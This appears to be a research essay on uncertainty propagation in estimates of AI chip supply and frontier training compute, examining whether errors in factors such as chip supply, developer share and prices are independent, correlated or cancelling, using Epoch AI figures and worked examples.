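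The four companies used over 90% of the packaging capacity and of the memory by value, but only about 12% of the advanced dies. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on chip production that year. Treating the factors as independent does no harm here, because errors would have to raise the figure for dies about sevenfold to overturn the conclusion, and no plausible correlation between yields and prices would do that. But an analyst who wanted an interval for the number of chips made would have to consider more carefully which errors are correlated.

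A reader can often tell from published figures whether the analyst treated two factors as independent. The table extends the earlier check on Google DeepMind's chips to two more of Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Each of the three estimates is the product of two factors. For Google DeepMind and Meta, these are the number of working chips and the laboratory's share of them. For Anthropic, they are electrical power and chips per megawatt. The Meta figures leave out the small amount of computing the company rents.

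| Estimate | Ratios of the two factors | Ratio if correlation is 0 | If 0.5 | If 1 | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.74 and 2.09 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.90 and 1.36 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.75 and 2.45 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

In every row, the published ratio matches the one expected if the errors were independent. Epoch AI uses correlations elsewhere in these models, including one of 0.5 between two components of DeepMind's share, but not between the two main factors. The match indicates that Epoch AI sampled those factors independently, but it is not evidence that their errors are independent in reality.

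The same check works for older estimates. Cottier and colleagues sampled each input to their cost model from its own distribution. They considered the price of a GPU accurate to within a factor of 2 and the number of chip-hours in a run to within a factor of 3, so the ratios of the highest to the lowest plausible value are 4 and 9. The ratio for the cost is 13 if the errors are independent and 36 if they are perfectly correlated. Cottier and colleagues reported that the true cost of the hardware and energy for a run was likely to be between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate, a ratio of about 13.

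Analysts commonly assume the factors are independent, but that alone is a weak argument for doing so, because simulation software makes independence the easiest option. The shared assumption does let readers compare the widths of different estimates without checking what each analyst assumed about correlation.

### A test against past years

The best support for independence would be a forecast that assumed it and then turned out to have intervals of the right width. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) came closest to such a test. It forecast how many AI models will exceed the compute thresholds that governments use in regulation. For the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, its 90% interval was 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

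Their model starts with the total compute used to train AI models, which grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5. They keep the split between training and other uses of AI computing fixed. They draw the largest model share, the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the biggest model, from a range of 0.05 to 0.50. This share differs from the developer share in the chip-to-run chain.

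An allocation gradient, drawn from a range of 0.9 to 1.1, then determines how compute is divided between large and small models. With a gradient of 1, models a tenth of the size get a tenth as much compute in total, which is enough to train about as many of them as of the larger models. Finally, Kumar and Manning count the models above each threshold. They repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

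Kumar and Manning give separate distributions for growth, the largest model share and the gradient, and describe no joint distribution, so the draws appear to be independent. Assuming independence has little effect in the short term on the estimated size of the largest run, which is total training compute multiplied by the largest model share. Growth over one year has a 90% interval of about 3.3 to 4.9, a ratio of 1.5 between the top and bottom, while the range for the largest model share has a ratio of 10. If both ranges are treated as 90% intervals, the interval for their product has a ratio of 10.4 if they are independent and 12.5 if their correlation is 0.5.

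Kumar and Manning checked the model by comparing its output for 2020 to 2023 with the number of models that developers had released. All 24 of the observed counts, which covered different years and thresholds, fell inside the 90% intervals. If assuming independence had made the intervals much too narrow, some of the counts should have fallen outside them.

The result is less impressive than it looks because Kumar and Manning fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included all four years on which they tested it. A model usually does better on the data used to fit it than on new data. Four of the 24 counts were also zero because nobody had released an AI model that large, so those counts were hard to get wrong.

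The 20 remaining counts overlap heavily. A model above 1e24 FLOP is also above 1e23, and an unusually busy year raises the counts at several thresholds at once. This overlap makes the perfect score weaker evidence. Suppose the intervals were so narrow that each had only a 70% chance of containing the true count. If the 20 counts were independent, the chance of all of them falling inside would be less than 1 in 1,000. If each year's counts rise and fall together, there are effectively only four tests, and the chance of a perfect score is 24%. Intervals with a 90% chance of containing the true count would get a perfect score on those four tests 66% of the time. The retrodiction therefore favors well-sized intervals over narrow ones by less than three to one, even before accounting for the overlap with the fitted data.

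Counting models is also an indirect way to test an interval for the largest run. If the biggest model tends to take a larger share of total compute when that total is higher than expected, the size of the largest run will vary more than it would under independence. But the number of models above a low threshold will vary less, because the additional compute allows more models while the biggest one's larger share leaves less for the rest. A forecast that assumed independence could pass a test on the number of models and still give too narrow an interval for the largest run.

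## The case that independence makes the intervals too narrow

In the early 1990s, some risk analysts worried that others were applying Monte Carlo simulation uncritically. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules of thumb for when an analyst can safely ignore a correlation because estimating it better would add little precision. They derived expressions for normal and lognormal inputs with linear correlations from standard error-propagation formulas.

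Under the two-factor formula, a correlation of ρ between equally uncertain factors raises the variance by exactly the fraction ρ. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds 30% to the variance and 14% to the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale. If one factor's interval is ten times as wide as the other's on that scale, a correlation of 0.5 widens the combined interval by only 5%, though even that matters when the interval is very wide.

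Under this rule, few pairs of factors in the chip-to-run chain are unequal enough for their correlation to be ignored. The four uncertain factors in the hypothetical OpenAI run had ratios from 1.75 to 4, so the widest interval is only 2.5 times as wide as the narrowest on a logarithmic scale. Even for that pair, a correlation of 0.5 would add about a third to the variance.

### Not knowing a correlation

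Analysts usually leave correlations out because they have no data on them. But leaving them out assumes independence, which is a specific claim about how two quantities are related and needs evidence like any other claim. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, reject lack of data as a reason to ignore dependence, and count the idea that ignoring it is fine among the "pernicious myths" of risk analysis.

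In one of their illustrations, two events have probabilities of 29% and 22%. The probability that both happen is 6.4% if the events are independent, 22% if the rarer one happens only when the other does, and zero if they can't happen together. Someone who knows only the two separate probabilities can conclude that the answer is between 0 and 22%, but would have to assume independence without evidence to give 6.4%.

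Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that chip supply will exceed some high level and a 10% chance that the leading developer's share will exceed another. The chance of both is 1% if the errors in the two estimates are independent, about 3% if their correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

Ferson and colleagues also describe common-cause failures, in which a single fire or flood disables several components that engineers had expected to fail independently. In practice, these failures often account for more of the risk than random hardware faults. A slump in AI spending could similarly affect several parts of the chain at once, though we can't infer the size of that effect from experience with hardware.

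Ferson and Long (1995), in *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments*, warned that Monte Carlo simulation can give overly optimistic results when the analyst has no information about correlations. They proposed calculating bounds that hold whatever the dependence is, so that the uncertainty around an estimate would be no narrower than the data justify.

A defender of independence can fairly reply that not knowing the correlation doesn't by itself make the interval too narrow, unless the reader wants an interval that holds in the worst case. The variance of the product is linear in ρ, so an analyst who thinks correlations of −0.5 and 0.5 are equally likely gets the same variance, on average, as one who assumes zero. To show that the interval is too narrow, a critic needs a reason to expect that the correlations mostly widen it.

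Work in life cycle assessment, which estimates the environmental impact of products, supports this more limited conclusion. Most studies in that field ignore correlations between inputs. *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment* (Groen and Heijungs, 2017) uses an artificial case of electricity production to show that including correlations can raise or lower the variance of the result. It also shows that an analytical formula that needs little data can predict the direction and size of the effect. In that example, the formula gave about the same variance as random sampling.

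A positive correlation between two factors widens the interval when the analyst multiplies them and narrows it when the analyst divides one by the other. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing at the end of 2024 by dividing its rate of cloud spending by the price of an H100e-hour. The ratios of upper to lower bound for these two inputs are 1.64 and 1.67. The published result, 145,000 to 298,000 H100e, has a ratio of about 2.0, as independence implies. But reported spending may include costs other than chips, which would push up both the spending figure and the effective price. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the ratio would fall to 1.65.

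In *Parametrization to solve the issue of correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis*, Heijungs, Mondello and Guinée accept that correlations are hard to include in large studies, but argue that including them would make the studies more realistic and might change their conclusions. Parametrization means using formulas to calculate correlated inputs from the more basic quantities they depend on. For a forecast of chip supply and developer share, the obvious basic quantity is demand for AI.

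### Demand as a common driver

Let D be the surprise in demand, measured in standard deviations from what the forecaster expected. The errors in the logarithms of supply and share can then be written as

e₁ = λ₁D + n₁

e₂ = λ₂D + n₂

The loadings λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strongly each factor responds to demand. The noise terms n₁ and n₂ represent events that affect only one factor, such as a factory fire or a developer's failed negotiation with a cloud company. They are independent of each other and of D.

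Multiplying the two errors together and averaging leaves only λ₁λ₂, because every term with noise in it averages to zero. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

ρ = λ₁λ₂ / (σ₁σ₂)

Suppose both loadings are positive, and demand explains a fraction h₁ of the variance of the first factor and h₂ of the second. Then λ₁ = σ₁√h₁ and λ₂ = σ₂√h₂, and the correlation between the factors is ρ = √(h₁h₂). For example, if demand explains half the variance of both supply and share, the correlation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

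In the 2030 example, the standard deviations are 1.17 for supply and 0.54 for share, so the loadings are 0.83 and 0.38. If demand is one standard deviation above expectations, supply is typically 2.3 times its median and the share is 1.5 times its median. Together they multiply the median run by about 3.4, from 6.3e29 to 2.1e30 FLOP. If demand is one standard deviation below expectations, the median run falls to 1.9e29 FLOP. The top of the 80% interval is 64 times the bottom, as calculated earlier for a correlation of 0.5, compared with 38 times under independence.

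Demand explains half the variance of each factor but 64% of the variance of their product, because its effects on the two factors add up in full while the noise terms partly cancel. Demand's share grows with more factors. If it explained half the variance of each of four equally uncertain factors, and raised all of them, it would explain 80% of the variance of the product.

A correlation of 0.5 requires a strong common driver, however. If demand explains only a tenth of the variance of each factor, the correlation is 0.1 and the ratio is 42, close to its value under independence. If demand explains half the variance of supply but none of the variance of share, the correlation is zero, no matter how large the boom is. And if a boom attracted so many new developers that the leader's share fell, λ₂ would be negative and the interval would narrow.

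The loading for supply also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used 98–99% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025. With the lines full, higher demand could have raised production only slightly in those quarters. Over five years chip makers can build more capacity, so a forecast for 2030 should have a larger loading than one for next quarter. The size of that loading, and how the leader's share responds to demand, can only be estimated from past booms and slumps.

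The model is still useful with rough guesses because the analyst estimates six loadings instead of the 15 correlations among six factors, and has to explain why two errors should be related. A guess that "demand explains a third of this" is easier to argue about than a correlation of 0.33.

### One wrong input, many wrong quarters

Unexpected demand matters much less in estimates of chips already sold, because the sellers' revenue already reflects it. Errors in those estimates are correlated mainly because the analyst uses the same uncertain number many times.

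Google's TPU chips are an example. Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make, then uses Broadcom's profit margin to estimate the price Google pays for it. It assumes a margin of 50–65% for every period after Broadcom's 2023 fiscal year. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin and $2,000 at a 50% margin. If an analyst assumes 60% and the true margin is 50%, Google got 25% more chips for its money than the analyst calculates, in every quarter and for every model.

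The price estimates for Nvidia's chips have a similar weakness. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so its revenue includes other parts, and how much these add per chip is uncertain. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for this. An error in the added amount would affect the estimates for both H100 and Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so the error would affect most of the global total.

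Suppose a company sold 1 million chips in each of ten quarters, and the estimate for each quarter has a standard deviation of 20%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 20% divided by √10, or 6.3%. If all ten quarters have the same error, nothing cancels and the standard deviation of the total stays at 20%.

| Errors in the ten quarters | Standard deviation of total | 90% interval for total |
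|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.3% | 9.0 to 11.0 million |
| Half the variance shared | 14.8% | 7.6 to 12.4 million |
| Fully shared | 20% | 6.7 to 13.3 million |

A simulation that draws a new price every quarter produces the first, narrower interval. If all of the error is shared across quarters, this nominal 90% interval has only a 40% chance of containing the true total. If half the variance is shared, the chance is about 52%. Adding more quarters narrows the interval further relative to the total, but doesn't reduce the shared part of the error.

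Rapid growth reduces the difference slightly, because the latest quarters then make up most of the total and errors average out less across quarters. If sales triple every year, the independent case gives 7.9% instead of 6.3%.

Some shared assumptions cause errors that mostly cancel out. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's year-end inventory and spreads the parts in it over the preceding quarters. If it assigns too much to the fourth quarter, it assigns too little to the earlier ones, and the year's total hardly changes. This is one reason Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual estimates of chip components than in its quarterly ones. By contrast, a longer delay between a chip's sale and its first use always means fewer working chips. Drawing a separate delay for each type of chip would let long and short delays offset each other, which would be wrong if a general shortage of data centers or power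 caused the delays.

### What Epoch AI shares across periods

Epoch AI's documentation specifies some of these choices.

| Input | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Rounding of OpenAI's power figures | Independent for each year |
| Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025 | Correlation of 0.5 between the years |
| Delay before OpenAI's chips start work | One parameter for the model |
| Price of TSMC's most advanced (3 nm) wafers | One range for all quarters |
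| Nvidia H100 and H200 prices | One range per calendar year |
| Total sales of Amazon's Trainium2 chip | One total, divided among periods |

The first two rows are sensible. A company rounds each year's figure separately, but both spending figures came from the news outlet The Information, so any confusion about what counts as computing costs could affect both.

For Nvidia, the most important company, the documentation gives a price range for each year, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024. It does not specify whether a simulated history uses one price for the whole year or draws a new one each quarter, or whether a high price in 2024 makes a high price in 2025 more likely. Epoch AI also leaves most of the explanation of how it models uncertainty in chip ownership to the code. The ownership estimates build on the same sales model, so if that model overestimates the number of Nvidia chips,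 the figures for Microsoft, Meta and Google will all tend to be too high.

If each quarterly figure for Google's TPUs had an interval ratio of about 2, like most in Epoch AI's sales database, and the errors were independent, the ratio for the cumulative total would be about 1.3. The published interval for the TPUs that Google owned at the end of 2025 has a ratio of 1.48. This suggests that the model shares some of the error across quarters, though the inference depends on 2 being about right for a typical quarter.

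In at least one place, Epoch AI's figures imply perfect correlation rather than independence. It estimates that Google's TPU volume in the first quarter of 2026 was 232,000 to 399,000 of one model and 29,000 to 229,000 of another, for a total of 261,000 to 628,000. The total's lower and upper ends are exactly the sums of the two models' lower and upper ends, which is right only if the two errors always move together. Independent errors would give about 313,000 to 573,000. The true interval may be even narrower, because with a fixed budget, more of one model means fewer of the other.

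Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafer counts seem to share an error. Epoch AI divided TSMC's quarterly revenue by a fixed wafer price with a median of $20,000. Its counts for 2025 were higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis in all four quarters, by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. Independent errors of that size would typically leave the annual total about 5% off, but the difference was 8%. Epoch AI suggests that the true average price may have been higher than its fixed one. This is weak evidence, because four independent errors would all fall on the same side one time in eight, and SemiAnalysis's counts are also estimates.

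A disclosed total is the best protection against shared errors, because it limits how far all the quarters can be wrong together. In January 2026, according to its list of changes, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its Nvidia code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug alone would have pushed the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total barely changed. Google has disclosed no such total for its TPUs, and Amazon had disclosed none for its Trainium2 chips when Epoch AI first estimated their number.

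### The Trainium2 estimate

Trainium2 is an AI chip that Amazon designed and uses in its own data centers. Its largest user is Anthropic, for which Amazon built a group of data centers called Project Rainier. In a January 2026 update, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that two of these sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, perhaps half of all those deployed. It therefore put the total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

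They had some evidence for the assumption of about half. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 chips had grown by 150% in a single quarter as Project Rainier came into use, which implied that the two sites were a large part of the fleet. But some of Anthropic's chips predated the sites, and Amazon used others itself. Morgan Stanley had forecast from packaging orders that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be made in 2025, though You and colleagues thought this now looked too low.

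On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". That might mean delivered or already operating, and the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI allows about 10% for these ambiguities, which is far too little to bring Amazon's figure within the original range. On March 23 it cut its estimate to 1.4 million. Because Epoch AI had estimated one total and divided it among periods, its estimates for every period had been too high by a similar factor.

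| Period | First estimate | Revised estimate | First ÷ revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 1.7 |
| First half of 2025 | 850,000 | 450,000 | 1.9 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,150,000 | 650,000 | 1.8 |
| Total | 2,500,000 | 1,400,000 | 1.8 |

An analyst who had given each period an independent error would have expected some of this error to cancel. The effect on estimates of the world's chip stock was small, because 1.1 million Trainium2 chips equal only about 0.7 million H100s, out of a total of about 20 million. The effect is much larger on an estimate of Anthropic's compute that relies on the number of Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI had also said Trainium was the chip family it was least confident about.

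Epoch AI later published a simulation based on the data-center evidence without fully taking Amazon's figure into account. It has four inputs:

- The Indiana site has 500,000 to 1 million chips, with a central estimate of 714,000.
- The Mississippi site has 190,000 to 540,000, with a central estimate of 320,000.
- The two sites hold 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips.
- Anthropic uses 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips.

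Adding the sites and dividing by the two percentages gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The last input has some support. Amazon reports that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million Trainium2 chips, which would be at least 71% of 1.4 million.

The true figure is inside this interval, at about the 10th percentile. The formula gives the same interval ratio, 2.1, if the four inputs are independent. So a simulation that assumed independence produced an interval wide enough to include the true figure, although Epoch AI chose its inputs after Amazon had announced that figure.

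The error in the original estimate is poor evidence against independence. You et al. chose their range of 2 to 3 million by judgment, not by multiplying distributions, so the range was too narrow for some reason other than an omitted correlation. If the later figures for the two sites are right, the first estimate put 1.26 times too many chips there, partly because You et al. accepted Amazon's plan to have a million running in Indiana by the end of the year. They also assumed that the sites held 52% of all Trainium2 chips, when the later figures imply 74%. Together, these two mistakes account for the factor of 1.8. Both raised the total, but two independent errors push a result in the same direction half the time.

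An analyst trying to distinguish neglected dependence from bad individual ranges would need many cases in which the true values of both the parts and the total are known. If the intervals for the parts contained the true values as often as they should, but the intervals for the totals did not, neglected dependence would be the likely cause. In the 2030 example, ignoring a correlation of 0.5 between supply and share means that a stated 80% interval has about a 74% chance of containing the true value. Detecting that difference reliably from totals alone would take more than 300 independent forecasts.

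## The case that errors in the factors cancel

Some correlations between factors come from how the analyst built the estimate and can be found by arithmetic alone. If the analyst calculates one factor by dividing by another, splits a known total into parts, or can describe the same speed in two ways, an error in one number causes an opposite error in another. Drawing those numbers independently makes the interval too wide. Companies' behavior could also make errors offset each other, for example if developers shorten their runs when hardware improves faster, but showing this requires evidence about the industry.

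### Shares calculated from a total

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share of the world's AI chips by dividing the company's roughly 1.7 million H100e by the number working worldwide, which is 12 million or 16 million depending on the deployment lag. The share is 14.2% with the smaller total and 10.6% with the larger, which is why the published range is about 10–15%. The chip-to-run chain then multiplies the share by the same total.

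| World total | Share | OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 14.2% | 1.7 million |
| 16 million | 10.6% | 1.7 million |
| 12 million | 10.6% | 1.3 million |
| 16 million | 14.2% | 2.3 million |

The figures of 1.3 million and 2.3 million are wrong because each comes from dividing by one total and multiplying by the other. A simulation that picks the total and the share independently will produce one of them half the time.

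The errors also cancel with continuous distributions. Let K be the number of chips the developer uses, so that s = K/N. If the errors in ln K and ln N are e_K and e_N, the error in ln s is e_K − e_N. Adding the error in ln N leaves only e_K. If e_K and e_N are independent, the variance of ln(N × s) is σ_K². An analyst who treats N and s as independent gets σ_K² + 2σ_N², which counts the uncertainty about the world total twice even though it cancels.

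Wrongly assuming that the world total and OpenAI's share are independent widens the interval for OpenAI's chips only slightly. That interval has a ratio of 1.75, and a world total of 12 to 16 million has a ratio of 1.33. If both are treated as 90% intervals, the mistake raises the ratio for OpenAI's chips from 1.75 to 2.0. If the world total had a ratio of 2, the mistake would raise it to 3.1.

Errors cancel less completely when the analyst has other evidence about the share. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI relied partly on proportions, such as a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's AI computing went to its cloud business. But it also used numbers of chips, reasoning that business customers of Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, probably used less than 1 million H100e, or under half of the cloud business's roughly 2 million. If Google had more chips than estimated,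 1 million would be a smaller share. Errors in the estimates of Google's fleet and DeepMind's share should therefore partly offset each other. A correlation of −0.5 between them would cut the ratio for DeepMind's chips from 2.5 to 1.9.

The errors no longer cancel if the analyst divides by one total and multiplies by another. For example, multiplying OpenAI's 10.6% share of working chips by the 20 million that chip makers had sold gives 2.1 million H100e, which is 25% too many.

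Forecasts can have the same problem. Dean estimated from reports of OpenAI's costs that the company was using 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and divided this by a world stock of 8.5 million to get a share of about 5%. Dean then projected a share of 20% at the end of 2027, when the world would have 100 million H100e, which gives OpenAI 20 million.

Epoch AI's later figures imply a smaller stock at the end of 2024, about 6.7 million. OpenAI's share would then have been 6.9%, which leaves the 2024 estimate at 460,000. But an analyst who started from 6.9%, assumed the share would grow at the rate Dean expected and kept the stock forecast of 100 million would get about 25 million for 2027.

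An analyst can avoid this by forecasting growth from the same starting point. If the world total grows by a factor of g and the share by a factor of h, the forecast is N × g × (K/N) × h, or K × g × h, and today's total cancels again. The errors in g and h remain. In Dean's forecast, more than 90% of the 2027 stock consists of chips made after 2024, so cancelling today's total does little to reduce the main uncertainty.

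### Parts of a fixed total

When an analyst divides Nvidia's revenue among generations of chips, every dollar wrongly assigned to Hopper is missing from Blackwell's total. The chip counts through October 2025 show errors in opposite directions. The last row counts each Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100e, Epoch AI's figure for the GB200.

| | Epoch AI's revenue model | Nvidia's disclosure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
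| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| All chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| All chips, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

If both errors had gone in the same direction, the estimated total number of chips would have been 11% off. Independent errors of this size would typically have made it 8% off. The actual error was only 2%. In H100e, the corresponding figures are 13%, 10% and 7%. The errors cancel less there because the missing Blackwell chips are worth 1.16 million H100e and the extra Hopper chips 0.3 million.

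This is one comparison, and two independent errors go in opposite directions half the time. The accounting is a better reason to expect some cancellation, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. At its average 2025 price of about $25,600 per Hopper chip, the 300,000 extra chips represent $7.7 billion, enough to buy about 210,000 GB200s at $37,000 each. That is less than half of the 460,000 missing Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also have been too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper variants than Epoch AI assumed.

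Suppose Nvidia earned $40 billion in a quarter, and an analyst thinks that 20–40% of it came from Hopper chips and the rest from GB200s. At the prices above, the total is 2.50 million H100e if Hopper's share was 20% and 2.27 million if it was 40%. If the analyst instead gives Hopper revenue a range of $8–16 billion and GB200 revenue an independent range of $24–32 billion, the estimate runs from about 2.07 to 2.70 million, an interval nearly three times as wide. Many of the random draws behind that interval have total revenue above or below $40 billion, which is inconsistent with Nvidia's accounts.

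A careful simulation prevents this by drawing the split once or by rescaling the parts. Epoch AI rescales the shares of Google's TPU models so that they always add up to 100%. Its results therefore already include this cancellation, and adding a further negative correlation between the models would make the interval too narrow.

A fixed total is also less useful to someone who needs only one of the parts. If an analyst wants to know how many chips were available for a training run that used only Blackwell chips, the extra Hopper chips do not correct the 15% shortfall.

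### Two ways to describe the same speed

An H100 that performs 495 trillion operations per second is working at 50% of its 16-bit peak or 25% of its 8-bit peak. Epoch AI pointed out that the starting speed in its 2025 forecast of model counts could correspond to either. Switching from the 16-bit to the 8-bit peak doubles p and halves u, so their product stays the same.

Suppose an analyst knows the speed but not which description the source used, and draws peak speed and utilization independently. A quarter of the draws combine the 16-bit peak with 25%, giving 247 trillion operations per second. Another quarter combine the 8-bit peak with 50%, giving 990 trillion. These results differ by a factor of four, even though the analyst knew the chip's speed. The higher result equals the chip's entire 16-bit peak, which is at least twice what large runs usually achieve.

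Epoch AI's forecast gave peak speed a range of 990 to 1,979 trillion operations per second and utilization a range of 20–60%. If both are 80% intervals and the draws are independent, the top of the 80% interval for achieved speed is 3.7 times the bottom. If the utilization range comes from runs measured against the 16-bit peak, the analyst should fix peak speed at 990 trillion, which reduces the ratio to 3 and lowers the median from 485 to 343 trillion. Mismatched definitions can therefore bias the central estimate as well as widen the interval, and modeling a negative correlation between peak speed and utilization would correct only the width.

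The errors cancel only partly if the analyst doesn't know which number length the developer used. Training with 8-bit numbers can make a run faster. If it raised the speed in this example by 30%, utilization would be about 33% of the 8-bit peak, so u would fall by about a third while p doubled. The actual speedup depends on engineering and can't be derived from the definitions.

Chip counts need the same care. Nvidia's chief executive put the number of Blackwell chips at 6 million, but that figure counts the two dies, or pieces of silicon, in each chip separately. Six million dies at 1.27 H100e each and 3 million chips at 2.53 each both come to 7.6 million H100e. Multiplying 6 million by 2.53 would double the total.

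When Epoch AI converts chips to H100e, it makes an exception for chips that have no 8-bit mode and uses their 16-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode therefore counts as half an H100e. If the analyst then multiplies by 990 trillion, the result is only half the chip's real 16-bit speed.

### Starting from the developer's own chips

Analysts who expect these errors to cancel have a simple remedy for the circular share, which is to leave out the world total altogether:

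C = K × a × p × u × t

Heijungs, Mondello and Guinée recommend this parametrization, in which K replaces two quantities that depend on each other. Analysts usually calculate K from electrical power or spending.

The power estimate begins with figures from OpenAI's chief financial officer, who put the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Epoch AI allows for rounding, errors in OpenAI's accounting and the chance that the figures include cooling, and estimates a median of 1.95 gigawatts for the end of 2025.

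An H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090, including each chip's share of the server and other computing equipment. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s or 480 GB200s (1,210 H100e). The mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling gives 1.74 million H100e, or about 890 per megawatt.

The spending estimate starts from reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these annual totals to estimate the spending rate at the end of the year, then divides that rate by the price of an H100e-hour, as it did for Anthropic. If spending grew at a steady rate, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.64 million H100e then implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

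| Date | From power, H100e (90% interval) | From spending, H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The two medians for 2025 are only 6% apart. For 2024, the spending estimate is 32% higher and lies just above the top of the power interval. If the errors are independent, intervals this wide would produce a gap of at least 32% in either direction about 40% of the time. Under steady growth, the spending figures match 506,000 H100e at about $2.30 an hour and 384,000 at about $3.00. H100s rented for prices in the low $2 range for much of 2024, so price alone probably doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI's spending may have been lower at the end of 2024 than steady growth implies.

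Epoch AI uses the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year and the spending method needs more assumptions. Combining the two estimates for 2025 would reduce the interval ratio from 1.75 to about 1.6 if their errors were independent. But they share at least one possible source of error, since both seem to omit the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the estimates by up to about 25%. Omitting them makes sense when estimating the compute for a training run, since OpenAI probably can't reassign them to research.

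The method works best when the developer's data centers are known. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had two large ones at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 held 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and Colossus 2 held at least 110,000 GB200s, for a total of 554,000 H100e. Allowing for rented chips and the possibility that more of Colossus 2 was already running, Epoch AI estimates 587,000 to 787,000 H100e, so the high end is only 1.34 times the low end. Google DeepMind is at the other extreme, because Google doesn't publish how much power the laboratory uses or how much it spends on computing. The analyst still has to multiply Google's chip fleet by DeepMind's share of it.

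An estimate that starts from power still depends partly on Nvidia's sales, because the mix of chips affects the computing power per megawatt. For a fleet with the same mix as Nvidia's total sales, replacing Epoch AI's modeled counts with Nvidia's disclosed ones raises that figure by about 3%.

### What the shorter chain leaves out

Power and spending figures show how many chips a developer had in the past, but not how many it will have in 2028. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold according to the power estimates and 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates. The two methods almost agree about 2025, but another year of growth at those rates would give 7.9 million H100e at the end of 2026 using the power estimates and 5.3 million using the spending estimates.

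Company plans can help a forecaster who drops N and s from the formula. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. But reaching that capacity depends on whether chip makers can produce enough chips and how many other companies buy, so the forecaster still has to consider supply and competition.

Even for a past run, the analyst needs the allocation, utilization and run length. With the earlier example's ratios of 4, 3 and 2.2 for these factors, the hypothetical OpenAI run had an interval ratio of 7.5. Drawing world supply and share independently would raise that to 7.8, or to 9.4 if the world total had a ratio of 2. Knowing exactly how many chips OpenAI had would lower the ratio only from 7.5 to 6.9.

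Spending data don't show the allocation either. OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI could not separate training from other research in that total. An analyst also can't simply apply the allocation of a smaller developer with better records. Denain and Wu argue that frontier companies have to try many research directions at scale, while companies behind them can learn from the leaders' results and put more of their computing into the final run.

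## Whether chip supply and developer share rise together

The argument that a boom creates a positive correlation between errors in chip supply and developer share depends on demand raising both. Supply and the leading developers' share have both grown since 2024, which makes this plausible but doesn't show that the forecast errors are correlated.

### Lab compute against world compute

The table compares OpenAI's compute, which Epoch AI estimated from the company's disclosed power, with all the AI chips sold worldwide. The shares are lower than the 11% in the worked estimate because the totals include chips that were not yet working.

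| End of year | Chips sold worldwide (H100e) | OpenAI's compute (H100e) | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 0.10 million | 6.6% |
| 2024 | 6.7 million | 0.39 million | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 20 million | 1.74 million | 8.7% |

In 2025 the world stock tripled and OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold, so its share rose by half. In 2024, on these numbers, the stock grew 4.3-fold and OpenAI's compute 3.7-fold, so its share fell slightly.

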